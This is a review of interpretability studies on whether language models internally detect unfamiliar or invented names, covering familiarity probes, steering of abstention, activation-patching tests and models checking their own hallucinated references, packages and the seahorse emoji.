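In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared famous, obscure and invented names in four models from Bielik, a family built for Polish. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Each prompt asked in Polish who or what the entity was and requested a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka measured the models' activity at the end of the prompt, several tokens after the name, because an unusual spelling has its most direct effect at the name.

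Besides training probes, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity was among the neurons of an MLP. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, its share of the total is:

pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ (sum of all the squared activities)

The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, is the sum of the squares of these shares. With four neurons, the IPR is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.25 if all four are equally active, so 1 ÷ IPR gives the effective number of active neurons. The hypothesis was that retrieving a memory would produce more concentrated activity than making something up. The entropy of the shares also measures how spread out the activity is.

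Neither formula is trained on labelled names, so each is less likely than a probe to pick up the style of the invented ones. But Brzezinka reported the better measure at the best layer, which inflates the score. To find out by how much, Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the selection each time. With shuffled labels, 5 per cent of the results still had an AUROC above about 0.70.

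The table gives the AUROC of the better concentration measure for athletes and the number of famous athletes about whom all five of a model's answers were correct.

| Model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Famous athletes always described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 of 42 |
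| Bielik 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 of 42 |

The signal separated famous athletes from obscure but real ones at least as well as from invented ones. Name length doesn't explain this. The number of tokens in a name separated famous from obscure athletes barely better than chance (0.52) in the two larger models, and scored 0.69 in the two smaller ones, still far below the signal.

Obscure and invented athletes were much harder to tell apart. The 1.5B model's score of 0.70 is about what shuffled labels can produce. Trained probes did better, at 0.82 to 0.91, so the activity does differ between the two groups. That difference could come from a faint memory of the obscure athletes or from the look of the invented names.

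Brzezinka treats the concentration scores for separating obscure names from invented ones as an upper limit on how much the names' look contributes to the near-perfect scores for separating famous names from invented ones. The limit isn't strict, because in the smaller models famous names had fewer tokens than obscure and invented names, which were about equally long. Such a difference could help separate famous names from invented ones without affecting the comparison between obscure and invented ones.

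The signal therefore mostly reflects familiarity rather than whether something exists. Brzezinka suggests using it to decide when a model should search for information or decline to answer, but warns against using it to tell an obscure entity from one that does not exist.

The study also shows how a probe can pick up the wording of a question. Probes trained on one kind of entity usually worked on the others, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, but some did badly when trained or tested on cities. The worst, trained on cities, scored 0.64 on athletes. The prompts about cities began with the Polish for "What is", and those about people with "Who is". When Brzezinka used "What do you know about" for both writers and cities, probes trained on writers scored almost perfectly on cities. Probes trained on cities still did less well on writers, and it is unclear why.

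### Does familiarity rise with popularity?

A signal that comes from memory should be stronger for names that appeared more often in a model's training data. In the study of twelve models, Brzezinka tested this with 1,200 real Polish entities and 240 invented names of similar token length, and sorted the real entities into ten equal bands by their Polish Wikipedia page views over a year.

Two of the four model families, Bielik and PLLuM, are adapted to Polish. PLLuM includes Llama and Mistral models trained further on Polish text. The other two families, Gemma-4 and Qwen3, are general multilingual models. The table shows the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views among the real entities, and how well the probe separated real from invented names in the largest model of each family.

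| Family | Correlation with page views | Real vs invented (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.93 |
| PLLuM | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | about 0 to 0.11 | 0.86 |

Size doesn't explain the differences between families, since the correlation stayed close to zero in Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Training on Polish text seems to matter more. The correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 in its PLLuM descendant. The names, the way they were split into tokens and the models' architecture stayed the same. These comparisons are the study's best evidence that the signal depends on memory, although PLLuM's developers also trained these models to follow instructions, which may have contributed to the increase.

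In Bielik-11B, the share of correct answers rose along with familiarity, from 6 per cent in the least-viewed band to 68 per cent in the most-viewed. The familiarity score also helped predict the model's errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views and entity type.

The results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are more ambiguous. Their probes separated real names from invented ones fairly well but gave similar scores to the most and least popular real entities. That could happen if the probes were mainly detecting the look of the invented names. A classifier that used only the letters of each name reached an AUROC of 0.79, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.1. The probes reached a d′ of 1.5 in Qwen3-14B and 2.1 in Bielik-11B. The look of the names could therefore account for much of the separation in Qwen3, but less of it in Bielik.

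Gemma-4 may still have a signal for familiarity despite the low correlation. In the study of famous and obscure names, Brzezinka trained probes on Gemma-4-12B to separate the two groups, and they had an average AUROC of 0.94. What a probe measures depends on the groups used to train it. The twelve-model study trained its probes on popular entities and invented names, so they may have used differences in spelling because those were easier to find.

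Page views are also an imperfect guide to what a model has read, especially because these were counted during a year that came after the models' training cutoffs. Models in the same family share training data, so the twelve models are closer to four independent cases. Both studies are by one author and use only Polish entities, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat them in other languages.

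### Changing the language of the question

Brzezinka also changed the question from Polish to English while keeping the name the same. Across four Bielik models and two Gemma-4 models, probes trained on one language kept 96 to 101 per cent of their AUROC in the other. But these probes had been trained on the same entities in the first language. When Brzezinka tested them on new entities, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100 per cent and the Gemma-4 probes only 74 to 93 per cent.

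The Bielik signal is fairly independent of the question's language, while part of what the Gemma-4 probes learned seems tied to the prompts or names in their training set. The test can't rule out an effect of the name's spelling in either model family, because the name never changed.

### Steering along the familiarity direction

The same study includes the steering experiment that moved Gemma-4-12B's abstention rate to 100 per cent and to zero. Brzezinka found the steering direction by subtracting the average layer-30 activity for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones. Without steering, the model abstained on 81 per cent of the obscure athletes and 64 per cent of the invented ones. If it had been responding to non-existence, it should have abstained most on the invented athletes. With only 42 names in each group, the gap between obscure and invented athletes could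 be due to chance.

As Brzezinka increased the push towards familiarity, the share of obscure and invented athletes for whom the model gave a fluent answer rose from 27 to 100 per cent. Random directions of the same size never made the model abstain, and they garbled every answer at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect.

This control shows that the effect depends on the direction, but the direction may contain more than familiarity. Famous athletes' names also look different from those of the other two groups, and the subtraction keeps every average difference between groups. Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to calculate it, and applied the push at every token while the model wrote its answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control abstention, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses it that way.

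Comparing unfamiliar athletes on whom the model abstained with those on whom it answered gave a second direction, at layer 44. It was nearly at right angles to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14). Pushing against it cut abstention on unfamiliar athletes from 73 to 36 per cent, but pushing along it had no effect on famous ones. Familiarity and the tendency to abstain therefore seem to be at least partly separate. In the larger set of names, Gemma-4-12B declined to answer 52 to 64 per cent of the time for real people but only 3 per cent for cities, which suggests that its tendency to abstain is especially strong for people.

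### Detecting invented names in a model's own answers

In these experiments the researchers supplied the names. A model can also make up a name itself, for example by citing a court case that never happened. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag such names while the model was still writing.

Several models wrote long, detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet checked the people, places, dates and citations in them using web search. A probe then learned to estimate the probability that each token belonged to an unsupported entity. An entity's score was the highest score among its tokens, because often only one part is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

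On answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small trained changes to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71. When the better probe was set to wrongly flag 10 per cent of the supported entities, it caught about 72 per cent of the unsupported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

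Errors in the labels affect both the probe's training and its testing. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, their checking procedure found 81 per cent of them but also flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities. The researchers counted an entity as hallucinated if the search didn't find enough information to decide, so they may have labelled some obscure real entities as hallucinated. This would train the probe to treat obscurity as a sign of invention.

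A probe attached to one model could also detect invented entities in text written by another model, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of what it scored on its own model's text. The probe has no access to the memory of the model that wrote the text, so it may use the memory of the model that reads it, or it may have learned what invented details tend to look like. Probes on larger models did better, as expected if the reading model's knowledge helps, but those probes also had more adjustable weights. The results don't show how much the probes rely on the reading model's memory and how much on the look of the details.

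Obeso and colleagues designed their method for invented entities, so it is less suited to false claims that connect real entities, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

### Why a familiar name can come with a wrong answer

A measure of how familiar a name is can't show which answers about it are correct. Suppose a model correctly answers six out of ten questions about a footballer. A score based only on the footballer's name is the same for all ten questions, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and its AUROC for that player is exactly 0.5. Across many players, the same score can still predict accuracy well, because models have learned more about some players than others. This is how Gottesman and Geva's probe could predict a model's average accuracy on an entity without identifying which of its answers were right.

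The Bielik models illustrate the difference. The smallest one separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 but did not describe any of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five answers. This strict count also penalised answers cut off by the length limit. The smallest model met a more lenient standard for 6 athletes, and the largest met it for 33. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

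Brzezinka also looked for a signal that separated correct from incorrect descriptions of the famous athletes, with inconsistent results. A probe in the 11B model reached 0.93, but the incorrect group had only nine athletes, and several other probes did no better than shuffled labels. In the twelve-model study, semantic entropy predicted errors about real entities more consistently, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81 in the largest model of each family. Semantic entropy depends on the answers as well as the name, so it can vary between questions about the same person.

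A probe can instead test whether a model knows a particular fact. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B statements such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and read the residual stream just before the answer. For 1,865 of the 3,669 entities, the model knew some facts but not others, which a single label of "known" or "unknown" would hide.

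The probe separated known from forgotten facts with an AUROC of 0.90, but the two groups were far apart. A fact counted as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely choices than among the least likely 30 per cent of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. A fact could therefore count as known even if the model failed to give the right answer.

The probe's accuracy also depended on the prompt. It fell from 82 to 76 per cent when a question came before the statement, to 75 per cent when facts about different entities came first, and to 65 per cent when other facts about the same entity did. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that the extra facts dilute the signal. The probe may also have relied partly on familiarity with the entity, which the extra facts could raise whether or not the model knew the next answer.

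Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal signals mostly show whether a model is using something it learned, not whether its answer is true. For example, much of the writing about Barack Obama mentions Chicago. A model that says he was born there is using a learned association to give a false answer, since he was born in Honolulu.

The researchers separated errors of this kind from plain guesses by blocking later tokens from reading the name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and unassociated if it depended on the name less. In Llama 3 8B, 16 per cent of the errors were associated.

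The probes and simpler measures separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Some difference is likely because of how the errors were sorted, since unassociated errors are by definition ones where the name had little influence. But the low AUROCs for associated errors also mean that a sizeable group of wrong answers looks much like correct ones inside the model.

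Associated errors are more common for popular subjects. In the least-viewed third of Cheang and colleagues' scale, nearly all errors were unassociated. In the most-viewed third, 14 per cent of all answers were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were associated, the kind that is hard to detect. A familiarity signal would be least useful for catching these, because the model has in fact learned the name.

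## Does the model use this signal when it decides what to say?

An internal signal detects unfamiliar names if its strength differs between familiar and unfamiliar ones. It steers the model if researchers can change the model's answers by changing the signal's strength. The model uses the signal if the answers it gives without intervention depend on that signal.

Probes show that the model contains the signal, and steering experiments show that changing the signal can change the model's answers, but neither shows that the model normally uses it to decide what to say. A model might abstain on unfamiliar names for another reason, such as finding no fact to report. Making the signal more accurate should by itself make the model's answers more honest, but only if those answers depend on the signal.

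### What a strong push can't show

To make Gemma 2 2B abstain, Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. Che and Li found that this steering raised the unknown-entity latent to about 118, far above its usual values. Without steering, across 400 questions about names the model knew little about, the latent's median strength at the end of the name was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7.

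Raising the latent to nearly four times its normal maximum may cause effects in later layers that it never causes at normal levels. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce exactly. Their proof applies to very weak steering as well as very strong steering, so we can't use it to judge how much a given amount of steering distorts the model.

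A small edit can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an edit can work through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose direction P has a strength of 4 on unknown names and 0 on known ones, but no later part of the model uses it. Direction Q can make the model abstain, but its strength is 0 on both kinds of name. A researcher looking for a direction that both separates known from unknown names and changes the answers may find the one halfway between P and Q, (P + Q)/√2.

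On unknown names, this halfway direction has a strength of 4/√2, or about 2.8. If the researcher copies that value into a prompt about a known name, the edit adds 2.8 × (P + Q)/√2, or 2P + 2Q. Q now has a strength of 2, which it never had on either kind of name, and the model abstains. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the halfway direction.

Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this inside MLPs, including in a test of factual recall. They argue that edits to the residual stream, where Che and Li made theirs, are less prone to the problem.

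### Keeping the signal within its normal range

Che and Li first repeated the published steering on 400 questions, and abstentions rose from 132 to 316. The phrase search that Ferrando and colleagues used would have counted 369 abstentions, so their counting method may partly explain the near-universal abstention they reported.

Che and Li then took another 400 questions and set the unknown-entity latent to chosen values, at the last token of the name only.

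| Strength of the latent | Abstentions (of 400) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (median 4.8) | 148 |
| 15.5, high but within the normal range | 154 |
| 118, as in the published steering | 196 |

The six extra abstentions at the high but normal value could be due to chance. Even the extreme value added only 48, compared with 184 in the repeat of the published steering. The published method also steers every later token in the prompt, so most of its effect seems to come from those tokens rather than the name.

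The known-entity latent did no better in a test that used two names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used the common name, and the common names also activated the latent more strongly. But when Che and Li copied the latent's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, accuracy did not improve. Copying the entire residual stream at the same token raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the information that helped the model was present at that token but not in the latent.

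Despite these failures, edits within the normal range can be strong enough to matter. Che and Li also tested a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to its average value on prompts that the model refused raised refusals by 29 points.

### Swapping values between names

Che and Li's main tests use pairs of questions with the same form, one about a name whose facts the model can recall and one about a name whose facts it can't. The model abstains more on the unknown names, and the tests measure how much of this natural difference follows the signal. There are three of them:

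- **Installation** copies the signal's value from the unknown name into the question about the known name. If the signal is enough to cause abstention, the model should now abstain about as often as it does on unknown names.
- **Removal** copies the value from the known name into the question about the unknown name. If abstention depends on the signal, the model should abstain less.
- **Restoration**, which Che and Li call downstream rescue, starts with an edit to an earlier layer that weakens the signal and reduces abstention on unknown names. The researchers then put the signal back to its original value in the later layer. If the earlier edit worked through the signal, the abstentions should return.

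Each result is a share:

installation = extra abstentions on known names ÷ natural difference

removal = lost abstentions on unknown names ÷ natural difference

restoration = abstentions recovered ÷ abstentions lost to the earlier edit

A share of 1 means that the signal accounts for the whole effect, and 0 means that it accounts for none of it.

Che and Li's signal in Llama 3.1 8B was a familiarity direction, a difference of averages calculated from names that were not in the test. Without any edit, the model abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known names and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a difference of 179.

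Installing the direction raised abstentions on the known names from 120 to 280, closing 160/179 (0.89) of the original gap between known and unknown names. Removing it lowered abstentions on the unknown names from 299 to 287, closing 12/179 (0.07) of that gap. Editing an earlier layer lowered abstentions on the unknown names from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought them back up to 262, reversing 13/50 (0.26) of the drop.

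The table also includes results for Gemma 2 2B and for a comparison case in Pythia-70M, a very small model. In the Pythia case, the signal is a set of 147 SAE latents for grammatical number, and the behaviour is choosing "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses".

| Signal | Installation | Removal | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: unknown-entity latent | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
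| Gemma: known-entity latent | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Gemma: familiarity direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Llama: familiarity direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Pythia: grammar latents | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The two published entity latents have much smaller effects than the grammar latents, which show what the results look like when a model relies on a signal. The Gemma tests used 148 pairs with a natural difference of 41 abstentions, and installing the unknown-entity latent's value added a net total of only five (13 new and eight lost), so much of the change may be noise. None of the four shares for the latents is clearly different from zero, but their 95 per cent intervals reach as high as 0.39, so a latent could still account for a third of the difference.

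The familiarity directions showed opposite patterns in the two larger models. In Llama, installing the direction's value was nearly enough to produce the abstention seen on unknown names, but removing it had little effect. In Gemma, removing it eliminated most of the difference in abstention, but installing it produced only about a quarter of that difference.

One possible explanation is that several signals affect abstention. If any one of them is enough to make Llama abstain, turning one off changes little because the others remain. If Gemma abstains only when several of them are on together, turning one off prevents abstention, but turning on just one doesn't cause it. Llama's low restoration share doesn't fit this explanation well, because restoring a signal that is sufficient by itself should have recovered most of the lost abstentions.

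Che and Li changed only one layer at one token, which may understate how much a model uses a signal. When they tested how often a model refuses instructions, setting the direction to zero in one place lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45. Gemma abstained much less often when Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from every layer's output, so that direction may matter at tokens after the name.

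The result also depends on the method used to write a value into the model. A second method matched the requested strengths of the grammar latents more precisely, but its restoration share was only 0.56, so Che and Li limit each conclusion to the edit they tested. In addition, all their questions about entities presuppose that the entity exists, as in "Who directed the movie *12 Angry Men*?" The shares might therefore differ for existence questions.

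### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Che and Li's pairs contain only names of real things. Galeone and colleagues studied invented names, and compared the direction that detects them with the direction that makes a model abstain. The cosine of the angle between two directions is the usual measure of how closely they align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If detecting an invented name and abstaining were the same thing inside the model, the cosine would be close to 1.

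In Gemma 2 2B, their probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real things. For the main comparison, they built both directions from the model's output weights, which contain a list of numbers for each token. Adding a token's list to the residual stream makes the model more likely to write that token.

They made the detecting direction by averaging the lists for cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately" and "There", and subtracting the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". This direction also separated invented from real things almost perfectly. For the abstaining direction, they subtracted the average for words such as "Yes" and "is" from the average for words such as "No" and "cannot". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

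Galeone and colleagues then tilted the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the abstaining one and pushed the model along the tilted direction. They tested this on new questions, including subtle fakes such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?"

| Questions | Abstained without the push | Abstained with the push |
|---|---|---|
| 30 about obvious fakes | 40% | 73% |
| 30 about subtle fakes | 13% | 60% |

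The push made the model wrongly decline only one of 55 questions about real things. This is a useful improvement, but it rests on few questions. Abstentions rose from four to 18, which is the increase from 13 to 60 per cent.

It is also unclear whether the tilt helped. In a preliminary test with 20 invented things, the model abstained on 60 per cent without a push, 85 per cent when pushed along the untilted detecting direction, and 90 per cent with the 15-degree tilt. The last two results differ by one question. The larger test compared the tilted push only with no push, so the detecting direction alone might have worked as well. In another test, pushing along the detecting direction cut invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. A direction can therefore strongly affect abstention even when it lies at 83 degrees to the direction that is supposed to control abstention.

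The angle itself is weak evidence. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Galeone and colleagues regard 0.12 as a small but real agreement because the values for four models ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

However, their word lists overlap. "I" is on the favoured side of both directions, "The" is on the disfavoured side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all token vectors had equal length and were at right angles to one another, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11 between the two directions. The real vectors don't meet these conditions, but the overlap could still explain much of the agreement between models.

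Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between the detecting and controlling directions does not predict whether researchers can steer a behaviour. They had hoped to contrast abstention with a behaviour that is easy to steer, wrapping output in formatting marks. A single direction both detected and controlled the formatting. But when they built a separate detecting direction from the model's activity, it was nearly at right angles to the controlling one, just as it was for invented names. The angle therefore depends on which detecting direction a researcher chooses.

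The 50 invented names were all obviously made up, so the probe may have separated them perfectly because they sound odd, which is a weaker reason for a model to abstain than unfamiliarity would be. But one attention head also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), which suggests that at least some of the signals reflect familiarity.

A probe of Gemma's internal activity separated every invented thing from every real one, but the model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things. Whatever the probe detected was not enough to make the model abstain reliably. This is the most secure finding, and it doesn't depend on angles.

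### A larger model with the same gap

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) looked for the same kind of latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary probe. Steering with this latent did not change how well the model's abstentions matched what it knew.

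Vicentino then switched off 200 chosen latents at once, which changed Qwen's behaviour far more than switching off 200 random ones did. But when another model checked the answers, the change was just a loss of accuracy. On known names, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and correct ones fell from 8 per cent to zero. The result therefore doesn't show that the chosen latents help Qwen decide when to answer.

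So comparing an edit with random edits can show that the chosen latents matter, but not what they do. The experiment is also hard to learn from because the model answers only 8 per cent of questions about "known" names correctly, and so has little knowledge to protect. The result still agrees with Che and Li's on the main point, that a latent can distinguish the names without controlling abstention at its normal strength.

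### Evidence that models do use confidence

The best evidence on the other side comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.

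In all four models, lower confidence the first time, when abstaining was not an option, predicted abstention the second time, when it was allowed. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a fall of 10 percentage points in confidence went with a rise of about 12 points in the chance of abstaining. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question did. Because the researchers measured confidence first, the decision to abstain could not have influenced it.

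They also steered Gemma 3 27B with a push of at most 6 per cent of the size of the residual stream, about a thirtieth of the push Ferrando and colleagues used. Across 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5 per cent of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent under the strongest push towards high confidence. Because the push was small, an effect this large is harder to dismiss as a distortion.

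However, Kumaran and colleagues found the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to the abstain option with questions where the preference was weak. The direction may therefore reflect the model's tendency to abstain as well as its confidence, and it would be surprising if steering along it didn't affect abstention.

Confidence in an answer is also different from familiarity with a name. A model choosing between four options can be confident because three are implausible, even if it doesn't recognise the person in the question. The study is some evidence that models use an internal measure of certainty when they abstain, but it doesn't show that they use the familiarity signal that probes find at the end of a name.

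### The same information, different answers

Some models appear not to use familiarity to decide when to abstain. In Brzezinka's study, probes could separate invented names from real ones in the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models. Yet none of these models abstained in any of its 1,600 answers, 400 of which were about invented people and places. Familiarity may still have affected what the models wrote.

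Gemma-4-12B abstained in 246 of its 400 answers about invented names. In a separate set of 42 famous athletes, it abstained mostly on those with the weakest familiarity signal (AUROC 0.96). Among obscure and invented athletes, the signal barely predicted whether the model would abstain (AUROC about 0.6). One explanation is that familiarity affects abstention only above some level, and below it other factors determine whether the model abstains.

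Galeone and colleagues found a similar spread among small models. In a test of 15 invented things, Llama 3.2 1B declined to answer every time, Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined about 40 per cent of the time, and Gemma 2 2B usually made something up. Llama answered questions about real things, so some information about which things were real must have affected its answers, though the researchers could not find how.

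A model may therefore describe an invented festival in detail even though the signal marked the name as unfamiliar. It may also decline to answer for another reason, as Qwen3-1.7B apparently did when a question mentioned a recent year.

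## Is the answer to an existence question a report on the model's own memory?

When a person says "yes, I've heard of that", we usually take it as a report on memory. A model may also answer "yes" because it recognises a name, but it may do so only because the name sounds plausible. It may be repeating a claim that many people made in its training text, true or not. Or researchers may have trained it on documents that describe an invented thing as real.

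| Source of the "yes" | Example | Does it exist? | Did training text treat it as real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | *Computational Methods in Systems Biology* | Yes | Yes |
| Plausibility | An invented book with a title close to a real one | No | No |
| Shared belief | The seahorse emoji | No | Some of it |
| Planted text | An invented company in documents written for an experiment | No | Yes |

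To find out where a reply came from, researchers have to ask follow-up questions, compare models or control the training.

### Asking a model about its own references

In 2023, models often cited books and papers that did not exist. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could detect these made-up references without looking anything up. The researchers asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics, or 1,000 titles per model, and searched the web for each exact title. The search found no match for 46.8 per cent of GPT-4's titles and 76.7 per cent of those from Llama 2 13B, the worst of the six. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

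The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. One was a direct query, an existence question such as "Is there a paper entitled...?" They asked it ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. They tried three wordings, two of which told the model that an AI had produced the reference.

An indirect query asks who wrote the paper. The researchers asked this three times in separate sessions, so the model could not see its earlier answers, and then had the same model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. They took the idea from police interviews, where detectives separate witnesses and ask them open questions. Two witnesses can easily agree on a false "yes", but they are less likely to invent the same details. In one of the paper's examples, a model said in one session that Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai wrote a survey, and in another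 that Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff wrote it.

For GPT-4, the simplest direct query separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.878 for the indirect query. The indirect query did better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Averaging the two methods gave the best result for every model, but neither worked well for GPT-3 or the smaller Llama models.

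A model only has to recognise a paper's title to answer a direct query, but it has to recall the authors to answer an indirect one. If it recognises a real paper but can't recall who wrote it, it will give inconsistent answers, and the indirect method will wrongly mark the paper as invented.

A model can also give consistent answers about a book that doesn't exist. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. All three times it was asked who wrote the book, it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another invented title, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, it named John W. Tukey, who wrote *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of three answers. The answers agreed because the model had learned about a real book with a similar title.

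Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models invent references partly because of how they generate text, since the models had information they could have used to identify many of the invented ones. The scores support this for GPT-4. But each model judged only titles it had generated, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 judged its titles better than another model trained on a lot of text would have.

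### Invented software packages

Spracklen and colleagues ran a similar test on software packages in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). They had 16 models write code and found that about a fifth of the packages the models recommended did not exist. When they asked some of the models whether particular packages were valid, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and a DeepSeek model were right more than 75 per cent of the time. A CodeLlama model did much worse because it called most packages valid.

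The same study gives a reason to be careful with consistency checks. The researchers reran each prompt that had led to an invented package ten more times, and the model repeated 43 per cent of the invented packages in all ten runs. A model can therefore repeat a name every time because it is the obvious name for a package that does that job, even if no such package was in the training text.

### Why a model's own errors are harder to catch

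A model that checks its own references or packages is judging names it assigned enough probability to write. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder this is than judging someone else's mistakes.

Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5 per cent right. The researchers then showed it each question again with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct. It accepted 98 per cent of its right answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67.

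For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o also wrote three wrong answers: a plausible one, one that anyone with basic knowledge should reject, and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma's d′ rose to 2.57 with the plausible answers and 5.08 with the unrelated ones. It also became less inclined to say "yes", although part of that change may come from the prompt, which now called the answer "the candidate's" instead of "your".

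Gemma's wrong answers tend to look right when Gemma checks them, because it has already ranked them above the alternatives. It did not select GPT-4o's wrong answers this way, so the gap doesn't mean that Gemma has less information about its own answers. For the same reason, tests with names that researchers or programs made up may overstate how well a model can catch the names it makes up itself.

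Gemma still rejected about a third of its own errors. It had always given the answer it found most probable, so if checking only repeated that judgement, it would have accepted every answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare answering to recall and checking to recognition. When the model checks an answer, it reads the question and the finished answer together and can detect that they fit badly. Among the wrong answers, the probability Gemma had given to the words did not predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48), but its stated confidence did (0.74).

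The researchers also looked at the line break right after the answer, which the model reads before the request to check. Activity there predicted the verdict better than stated confidence did. To test whether the model uses this activity, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages over many answers, which cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the normal activity at the line break in one middle layer, which recovered about 74 per cent of the loss. Disrupting the line break alone made no difference, apparently because the answer's last token carries much the same information.

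When Gemma checks an answer, it uses an internal evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. It can do this for anybody's answer, so although the evaluation is useful for catching errors, it isn't specifically knowledge about Gemma itself.

### The seahorse emoji

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard list of computer characters, has never approved a seahorse emoji. It rejected a proposal for one in 2018. None of the nine new emoji for 2026 is a seahorse, according to ETtoday's *9款全新Emoji曝光！碎裂笑臉、酸黃瓜都來了 最快秋季正式登場* (2026).

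In 2025, several leading models insisted that a seahorse emoji existed. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 switching between yes and no while it produced a string of horses, unicorns and sea creatures, and Claude did not do much better.

The researcher Theia Vogel used a method called the logit lens to examine Llama 3.3 70B, which made the same mistake. The method converts the residual stream at each layer into the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. In the later layers, Vogel found what looked like a combined representation of "seahorse" and "emoji", similar to what the model builds before it writes an emoji that does exist. The model's last step can only produce tokens in its vocabulary, which has no seahorse emoji, so it produced something close, such as a fish or a horse. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) treats this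 as a gap in the model's vocabulary. Once the wrong emoji is part of its input, the model may detect the mismatch and try again, which would explain the loops.

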